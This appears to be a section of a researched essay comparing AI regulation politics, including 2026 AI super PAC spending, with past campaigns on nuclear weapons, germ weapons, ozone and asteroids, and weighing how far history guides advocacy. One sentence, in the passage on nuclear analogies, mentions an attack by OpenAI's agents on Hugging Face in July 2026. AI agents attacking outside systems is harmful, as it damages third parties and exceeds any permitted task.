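AI companies and their critics have meanwhile begun spending on elections through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It modeled itself on a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its friends. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

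The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety supporters |
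| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Counts based on federal filings are lower. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a total of $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation. By this count, the pro-regulation side was better funded in this election, though much of its money also came from the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

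The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

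Leading the Future's record in November is less impressive given where it spent its money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how such groups give money to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns the groups some goodwill and improves their success rate. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network entered, and it lost all three. One was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, where the network backed Darline Graham, called "Data Center Darline" by her Democratic opponent. It spent more than $4 million on her.

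Public First's results split along party lines. The Democrats it backed in close races won, as did Scott Wiener, the author of California's two AI safety bills, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the Republicans that night, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing. The swing can't explain the loss of the one Democrat among the five, but a single race is weak evidence that the money mattered.

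Votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wanted, since no candidate's party was involved. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to ordinary planning rules. In an exit poll cited in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bill without having a view on catastrophic risk.

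Leading the Future's money may still be enough, because the group only has to stop laws from passing. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even with all 56 Democrats, reformers would need four Republicans, and then Trump's signature. Some Republicans are moving towards the reformers. Senator Josh Hawley now supports a national moratorium on data centres. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future spent more than $2 million helping to elect governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

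## Past campaigns against technological catastrophe

Scientists and campaigners have organised to prevent possible catastrophes before, sometimes against opponents at least as powerful as the AI companies. The cases below concern nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, the ozone layer and asteroids. Asteroids are a natural danger, but their case shows how governments treat a rare disaster when almost nobody profits from ignoring it.

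### The atomic scientists in Washington

On 3 October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Truman administration's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill. It would have given control of atomic energy to a commission of soldiers and civilians and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking secrecy rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it. Many other scientists who had worked on the bomb thought the bill would ruin physics.

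The scientists could respond quickly because the army had collected them in a few large laboratories, which stayed in touch by telephone and telegram. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

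According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought McMahon's bill was weak on security and wanted the army to keep the weapons. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, ten months after the campaign began.

The scientists won less than they had hoped. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering the bill, and the final law allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. The new civilian commission oversaw the American arsenal's growth from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

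The scientists had also wanted international control. In March 1946 a government committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June and added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

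Scholars still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

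The scientists' movement shrank as the Cold War intensified. The Federation of American Scientists, which the movement founded in 1945, had about 3,000 members at its height, according to Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Wittner, a historian sympathetic to these campaigns, believes they still made governments more reluctant to use the bomb again.

### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Pacific, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. Fallout gave people everywhere a personal reason to care about nuclear weapons. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, started in 1957 and grew to about 25,000 members. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from 11,000 scientists in 49 countries on a petition to ban nuclear tests.

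In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, for a conference paid for by the businessman Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants spoke for themselves, not their governments, but some also advised those governments and could tell ministers what they had heard.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 after rushing through a last series of tests, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave the American and Soviet leaders a strong reason to show that they could agree on something. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space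 and under water.

Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on how to detect them. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 in a deep cavern. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* calls this claim an exaggeration. The Soviets suspected that inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three.

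At a 1962 meeting, Pugwash scientists proposed detecting underground nuclear tests with sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would record tremors without any inspectors. British Pugwash (2025) credits the meeting with influencing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the treaty did not use black boxes, because it left underground tests legal. If the meeting helped, it was probably by showing officials that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could work on such questions together.

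Outside reviewers also give Pugwash some credit. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, introduced a survey by the historian Paul Rubinson, funded by Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy. Rubinson found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played an important part in the 1963 treaty and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov had argued for such defences at a Pugwash meeting in 1964, but by 1972 he was listing the treaty among Pugwash's achievements. However, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, qualifies the claim of influence with the words "if they had any effect!"

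After 1963 there was much less fallout, but both superpowers went on to explode more bombs underground than they had tested above ground. Wittner thinks the protest movement faded partly because of its success. Many activists felt they could stop campaigning, and others turned to opposing the Vietnam War. In 1986 American seismologists finally placed instruments near the main Soviet test site, with support from an environmental group and several foundations. A treaty banning all tests followed ten years later, but it has never come into force.

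### The freeze campaign

By the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, told them in 1979 that most Americans would agree if the groups asked both superpowers to stop together. She published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" with three of these groups in April 1980.

Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and to leave elections until last. Supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze proposal on the ballot that November anyway, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. The campaign chose St. Louis for its headquarters instead of an East Coast city to show that it was mainstream.

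Ronald Reagan's talk of fighting a nuclear war created an opportunity for the nuclear freeze campaign. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a rally in New York. That autumn, referendums on a freeze covered about a third of the electorate, and voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held one. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. Press coverage had already declined, and films such as *The Day After* did not revive the movement.

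Although the superpowers never agreed to a nuclear freeze, Wittner argues in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the campaign succeeded, because Reagan changed his language and later his policy. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser Robert McFarlane later told Wittner that the administration had seen the campaign as a threat to its support in Congress. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by the historian Henry Maar, describes declassified memos in which White House officials expressed similar fears.

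In *Peace through strength*, Peterson (2011) complains that former members wrote most of the history of the nuclear freeze campaign, while historians of Reagan have largely ignored the threat it posed to him. There is good evidence from Reagan's own officials that the campaign influenced his speeches, but weaker evidence that it influenced the treaties. Those required a willing Soviet leader, and although Mikhail Gorbachev met Western campaigners and praised their ideas, his country's failing economy also gave him a strong reason to spend less on weapons.

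### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The public had almost no part in the next success. From 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, paid for research on how to avoid nuclear war and for contacts between American and Soviet experts. The foundation says it wanted to revive the study of international security (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). The MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989. With this support, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford worked out how the two countries could help each other secure and dismantle weapons.

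A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left nobody sure who would control some 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, both Democrats, proposed spending part of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. Their colleagues saw the proposal as foreign aid, and the two men withdrew it in mid-November.

Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Ashton Carter of Harvard to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. Carter had just finished a study of how Soviet control over the weapons might break down. He stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' staff, and two days later he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month. President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

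By 2009 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,514 warheads and destroy 768 long-range missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited. Russia kept a large arsenal, and between 2012 and 2014 it ended most of the cooperation.

In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study of what the foundations' money achieved, Soskis (2013) thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without their research, but almost certainly not as fast. The first proposal had failed in the same Congress only weeks before the second passed, which allows a rough comparison. It is only rough because other things changed besides Carter's briefing. The second bill had a Republican sponsor and a narrower purpose, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Even this much detail is unusual, as the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes evidence of foundations'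 influence on policy as often fragmentary.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

In 1967 about 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of the organisers. When his former colleague Henry Kissinger became Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Meselson argued to him that the United States had nothing to gain from germ weapons. He said that it already had nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might learn from its research how to make germ weapons as a cheap alternative.

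Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. He met little resistance because many military officers doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons.

The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Western negotiators accepted this because the Soviet Union opposed inspections, and because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

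The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Meselson himself found this plausible. He could investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team mapped where the victims had been on one day that April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

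Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001. The George W. Bush administration then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and might expose drug companies' secrets. The convention's support office opened in 2006 with three staff and still has only a handful, while the body that enforces the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has about 500.

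### Asilomar

Biologists were more successful at regulating their own experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the work when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments of this kind.

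Nobody seems to have broken the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and banned a few. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. It relaxed most of them over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than many people had feared.

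This was easier than limiting a weapon or an established product. The field was small, there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet, and the scientists wanted rules that would let them get back to work. The organisers also left the hardest subjects, biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was preparing to use genetic engineering in its weapons programme.

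### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the government banned most of these sprays in 1978. Manufacturers disputed the science, and their sales of CFCs for other uses grew for several years. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force a decision on further limits.

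In March 1985 governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above its station fell sharply every spring. Satellite images soon showed a hole larger than the United States. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of CFCs by 1999.

Although the ozone hole alarmed the public, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators in Montreal relied mainly on the older theory that CFCs deplete ozone. The structure of the industry mattered at least as much. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986 American manufacturers endorsed international limits, partly because they feared a national law that would bind them but not their European competitors. They also expected to profit from selling substitutes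 once CFCs became scarce.

Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol so that governments could tighten it. Panels of scientists and engineers report on new evidence, and a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts without every country ratifying the change. Members may not trade in CFCs with outsiders, which gave other countries a reason to join. In 1990 the members agreed to end nearly all production of CFCs by 2000, and two years later rich countries brought their deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help cover the cost.

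Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is easy to check, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the rise soon stopped. The main problem the treaty left was that many of the substitutes for CFCs warm the climate. Governments did not agree to reduce those until 2016. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

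### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. A small group of astronomers then began asking for a systematic search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. They had a detailed plan by 1992. In July 1994 television viewers saw fragments of a comet leave marks on Jupiter about as wide as the Earth.

In 1998 NASA promised Congress that within ten years it would find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It met that goal about two years late, and astronomers have now found roughly 95 per cent. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020 but did not fund the search, and astronomers have found only about 45 per cent of them.

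In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A change of 73 seconds would have counted as a success. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth would need years of warning, so gaps in the search for such asteroids may be a bigger weakness than the deflection technology. NASA plans a 2027 launch for a telescope designed to fill those gaps.

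Hardly anyone opposed the search for dangerous asteroids. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, but he was objecting to early work on deflection, not to the search. The main obstacle was that other projects had keener supporters. A meteor that injured about 1,500 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 helped to increase funding for the search.

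### How the campaigns compare

The times below run from the first organised effort or public warning to the main result.

| Campaign | Time taken | Organised opposition | Can outsiders check? | Warning event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of atomic energy | 10 months, 1945–46 | Army and senior officials | Not needed for a domestic law | Hiroshima |
| Test ban | 9 years, 1954–63 | Weapons laboratories and officers | Yes, except underground | Bikini fallout, then the Cuban crisis |
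| Nuclear freeze | Never adopted | Reagan administration | Partly, by satellite | None |
| Nunn-Lugar programme | 8 years from the first grants, 4 months from the coup | Members of Congress hostile to foreign aid | Yes, Americans worked on site | Moscow coup |
| Biological weapons ban | 5 years, 1967–72 | Weak | No | None on a large scale |
| Genetic engineering rules | 2 years, 1974–76 | Some scientists | Partly, through grants | Berg's planned experiment |
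| Ozone treaty | 13 years, 1974–87 | Chemical companies, until 1986 | Yes, by sampling the air | Antarctic ozone hole |
| Asteroid search | 18 years, 1980–98 | Almost none | Yes, by counting discoveries | Comet hitting Jupiter |

Chemical companies fought limits on CFCs for a decade, but the ozone treaty still took less time than the asteroid search, which had no opponents. The ozone campaigners had a court case that forced a government to decide, and the astronomers had nothing similar. Verification seems to affect whether an agreement works more than whether governments sign it. Governments took five years to agree on a germ weapons ban that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then broke it for almost two decades.

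### What AI has in common with these cases

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them depend on advanced chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer. But a chemical company could replace CFCs with another product and keep its customers. Limits on the most capable AI would restrict the product that AI companies compete to sell, and no safer substitute is ready.

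The rivalry between governments is closer to the nuclear case. American and Chinese leaders both see AI as a source of military and economic power, and the country in the lead has the most to lose from a limit. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept an agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were equally vulnerable and each saw a benefit in restraint.

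Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is software, so people can copy and hide it. It also develops faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead the work, whereas governments led the bomb project. Finally, people don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed many people but killed nobody.

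Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful despite these differences, because scholars use it for more than finding a treaty to copy. It can also show which approaches to avoid. For example, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos despite extreme security. A company or government that plans to build a secret lead and use it for safety work at the last moment may therefore find that it has no lead. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since ministers in 1946 seriously considered giving their most powerful weapon to an international body.

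That argument supports studying past cases more strongly than it supports relying on a single one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no analogy captures AI fully, but still uses nuclear arms control as its main guide, partly because AI researchers already know the ideas. Familiarity is a poor reason to choose a model. The history of biological weapons is less familiar but closer to AI in an important way, since the same laboratory and knowledge can serve medicine or war.

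Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement are meant to avoid that problem by monitoring chips, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was under past nuclear treaties, if governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but warn that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. A thief can also steal a trained model by copying a file, and nuclear material can't be stolen that way.

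In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, equipment and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI development together. They expect a halt to be necessary, but argue that even sceptics should want the ability to impose one. Building the off switch would take a great deal of preparation, and they list about 400 open research questions on AI governance.

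Barnett and Scher note that governments can probably observe each other's largest AI projects today because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. An agreement with a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Regular reviews and majority votes, like those of the Montreal Protocol, would let governments lower the limit without negotiating a new treaty, but would not help if a dangerous model needed so few chips that inspectors could no longer find them.

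Scientists from rival countries could work on such methods before their governments are ready to negotiate, as the Pugwash participants did with seismic instruments. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also covers, suggests that this will be harder for AI. Rivals can easily share simple safety ideas, but sharing complex ones requires close technical work that could reveal how each side's systems operate. A method for testing a model's safety may reveal a good deal about the model, whereas a seismometer near a test site reveals little about how to build a bomb.

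## How far historical cases can show what worked

Drawing a lesson for AI from the Baruch Plan or the Montreal Protocol assumes that we know why the plan failed and the treaty worked. Historians are often less sure about causes. Jamie Harris (2019), in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, gives the example of the First World War, where a century of debate has produced no stable agreement on which causes mattered most. Some of this disagreement may reflect career incentives rather than weak evidence, since scholars gain more from disputing an accepted explanation than from confirming it.

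### Why past movements can mislead

Successful movements attract more attention than failed ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 movements organise petitions, because petitioning is easy, and that a tenth of movements win, whether or not they petition. Nine of the ten winners will have petitioned. A reader who studies only the winners will think petitions are close to essential, and won't notice that 81 of the 90 losers petitioned too.

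Winners also tend to write the first histories. Thomas Clarkson published his account of the campaign against the slave trade in 1808, a year after Parliament abolished the trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that Clarkson saw the movement as a way to make his name. A map in Clarkson's book shows Quakers, Enlightenment philosophers and Clarkson himself as streams flowing into the abolition movement. The map makes abolition look like the natural result of accumulating good ideas. Brown disagrees, because most people who disapproved of slavery did nothing about it. Later the historian W. H. Lecky placed England's crusade against slavery among "the three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations, a verdict that HistPhil (2023) associates with Victorian self-regard.

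Historical cases are also hard to interpret because many causes act at once. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the year after the March on Washington of August 1963, but there had also been other peaceful protests and some violent resistance, and it is hard to say which of them led Congress to act. Harris also cites the sociologist Marco Giugni, who found that American environmental protest rose under Republican presidents while federal spending on the environment fell, and that the reverse happened under Democrats. The party in the White House probably explains most of both changes, but someone who saw only the figures for protest and spending might conclude that protest reduces spending.

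There are also few comparable cases, so the lesson a person draws can depend on which one they happen to know. Someone who knows only the First World War might conclude that escalation is a bad way to deal with an aggressive power, and miss that the history of the Second suggests appeasement is just as bad. The historian Richard Evans blames Britain's 1956 attack on Egypt on politicians trying to learn from appeasement.

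People who study history tend to find the lessons they already believed. Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal advocacy, has studied social movements since college. He sees decades of small legal wins in the civil rights movement, a disciplined focus on one narrow goal in the campaign for gay marriage, and moderate British abolitionists who succeeded decades before radical American ones. All three readings support gradual reform, and he thinks he may be projecting his own beliefs onto the past.

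Bollard's remark inspired a longer essay by a researcher at Social Change Lab, *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements* (JamesÖz, 2025). It shows how groups with incompatible strategies can all cite the civil rights movement. Those who favour disruption point to the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses. Community organisers cite Ella Baker, and lobbyists cite the coalition that lobbied Congress. Advocates seldom mention cases in which their favourite method failed, such as democracy protests that ended in a harsher dictatorship.

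One reader thought this was too humble, because people can study why successful movements succeeded. Police violently enforced the laws that civil rights protesters broke, even against people doing something as harmless as sitting in a particular seat, so each arrest showed what was wrong with the law. The reader argued that climate activists who throw soup at a painting also get arrested, but their arrests don't expose an unjust law. JamesÖz replied that luck and timing matter too. The founders of Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, had tried very similar campaigns a year before its launch, with little success. Another commenter had looked at the research on protests like the soup-throwing and thought that, if anything, the very weak evidence suggested a positive effect. So a plausible account of why a tactic worked in one place still needs testing before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

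In the same discussion, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said there was no great literature she could simply follow, and that she relied mostly on her own understanding of AI and its politics.

### The Sentience Institute's method

Harris wrote his 2019 post for the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. The institute works mainly on farmed animals but also considers future beings, such as AI systems that might have feelings. It has made one of the more careful attempts to draw usable advice from history.

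The institute begins by choosing movements that resemble the ones it wants to help. Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, lists nine features to compare, such as how recent a movement is, how rich it is, and whether beneficiaries or outsiders lead it. He thinks this last feature may explain a mistake by Extinction Rebellion, whose co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful civil resistance lasts three to six months. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three aims. It had taken its examples from the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and Indian independence, in which people campaigned for their own rights, whereas environmentalists mostly campaign on behalf of others. Future generations can't campaign for themselves, so by this test British antislavery is a better guide to long-term risk than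 women's suffrage.

Each study separates the chronology from the discussion of causes so readers can check one against the other. The researchers rely mostly on books by historians and social scientists. They ask whether a factor probably contributed to a result but usually don't estimate how much. This seriously limits the studies' use to a campaigner with a fixed budget, who needs to know whether lobbying did more than petitions.

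The institute then looks for the same pattern in other movements. Its study of the American anti-abortion movement suggested that a close alliance with the leaders of an established organisation could bring in substantial resources. But in the campaign against the death penalty, Harris found that formal support from religious leaders might bring little practical help from them or their congregations. A rule drawn from the anti-abortion study alone would have failed in this second case.

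By the end of the 2019 project, Harris had decided to give significantly less weight to most single cases and more to comparisons across countries, states or movements. His editor, Jacy Reese, had not noticeably changed his mind about how much people can learn from history.

### What Harris found in 2021

*Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) combines the institute's five completed studies with several by other researchers. The studies covered movements including antislavery, children's rights, Fair Trade, opposition to abortion and opposition to the death penalty. Harris scored each movement on 43 measures, such as how far it succeeded and what share of its resources went to each tactic, and looked for measures that rose and fell together.

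With so many measures and so few movements, some measures will appear related by chance. The 43 measures form 903 possible pairs. If none were really related, about 45 pairs would still pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. Harris did not test every pair, which reduces the number of chance results. He also left out some significant results that he considered especially misleading, which is reasonable but allows a researcher's expectations to influence which results are kept. He treated the statistics as only one input to his judgement.

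His main conclusion is that campaigners should concentrate on laws and institutions more than on individual behaviour. Fair Trade campaigns made many shoppers aware of the label without changing what most of them bought. Legislatures, however, sometimes acted before the public had changed its habits or even supported the law, and politicians' own attitudes mattered more than public opinion. He also found weak evidence that a law is harder to pass when the issue gets a lot of attention.

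Partial reforms did not prevent more radical ones later, but some had unwelcome effects. For example, American legal reformers wrote a model penal code, apparently to challenge the death penalty, but states used it to draft and defend new death penalty laws.

Such patterns need careful interpretation. For example, movements that spent more on campaigns against companies were less successful, but the successful movements included antislavery, whose eighteenth-century leaders had few large companies to negotiate with. Harris also knew of other evidence that company campaigns for farm animals are highly cost-effective in the short term.

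Harris advises new movements on behalf of future beings to become credible and professional before seeking mass support. As evidence, he contrasts two periods in the American campaign against the death penalty. The fairly successful recent efforts to suspend executions started with European institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, with grassroots groups joining later. Early twentieth-century campaigners had started with grassroots work in the states, and the litigation that followed won only a temporary victory in 1972.

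Harris also contrasts the British abolitionists, led in his account by members of Parliament, with the American Anti-Slavery Society, which sought a mass membership from the start. This comparison is weaker because most of the London committee's founders could not sit in Parliament, and its mass petitions began within a year. Slaveholding states also had their own seats in the American Congress, while the British colonies elected nobody to Parliament. The cases of cryonics and nanotechnology, whose advocates sought publicity before the fields had scientific standing, give the advice some independent support. Harris admits that nobody can say exactly when a movement should start appealing to the public.

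### Would slavery have ended anyway?

A historical outcome is **contingent** if it could easily have turned out otherwise. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill drew heavily on Brown's research to argue that the abolition of slavery was contingent. If he is right, a small group of advocates may have changed the values of the whole world, whereas if slavery was going to end anyway, they mainly affected when it ended.

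In *Moral Capital*, Brown (2006) connects the start of the British antislavery campaign with the American Revolution. Many people already thought slavery was wrong but had little reason to act. Slavery became a political issue during the quarrel over American independence, when each side used it against the other. Colonists blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters.

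In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Brown says that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without the abolitionists, but that abolition was "very unlikely" given how events looked in the eighteenth century. He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was inevitable but does not call it unlikely. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

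The best-known opposing argument is the economic one in Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution and that British capitalists then turned against a system they no longer needed. Economic historians have rejected the simplest version of this argument. The British slave trade was flourishing when the campaign against it began, and many of these historians think slavery in the colonies would have kept growing. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was unprofitable. He does accept that Barbados had become less profitable and that Britain had strategic reasons to end the trade in 1807.

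Brown points out that the richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, which counts against the view that wealth and education make societies more humane. He adds that machines would not necessarily have ended slavery, since slaves have also worked as servants, soldiers and officials. The structural argument he finds most plausible is that wider political participation gave power to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. He also concedes that historians have not settled how industrialisation and abolition were connected, although both took off in the same country at about the same time.

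As further evidence that abolition was contingent, 80,000 Hours says that only one persistent campaign to ban slavery ever got started. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there could have been only one campaign even if industrial society makes abolition likely. The first campaign would be expected in Britain, the first industrial country, and British warships and diplomats then spread abolition before other countries had time to start their own campaigns.

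Some critics accept that abolition was not inevitable but think MacAskill credits the wrong people. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that he singles out the Quaker Benjamin Lay and does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. On this view, war, revolution and payments to slave owners ended slavery, and moral persuasion did much less.

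Contingency alone therefore doesn't make advocacy valuable. If abolition depended on the American Revolution, it depended on something no abolitionist controlled. Advocates make the most difference when the outcome is still open and their work could help decide it.

Advocacy can also matter a great deal even when the result is certain. The act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people. If the campaign brought emancipation forward by ten years, it prevented roughly eight million years of enslavement. Speed may matter even more for long-term risks, because a safety law that was certain to pass in 2060 would not prevent a catastrophe in 2040.

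### Weaker and stronger methods

A quick survey of many movements can help with the shortage of cases, but its results may be unreliable. Herbert (2023), in *How can EA bring about the social change it desires?*, asked ChatGPT to sort 16 historical examples by strategy and judge which had succeeded. Mass mobilisation featured in seven of the nine it judged successful. Herbert had not checked the answers, called his method "very dodgy" and asked someone to redo the work properly.

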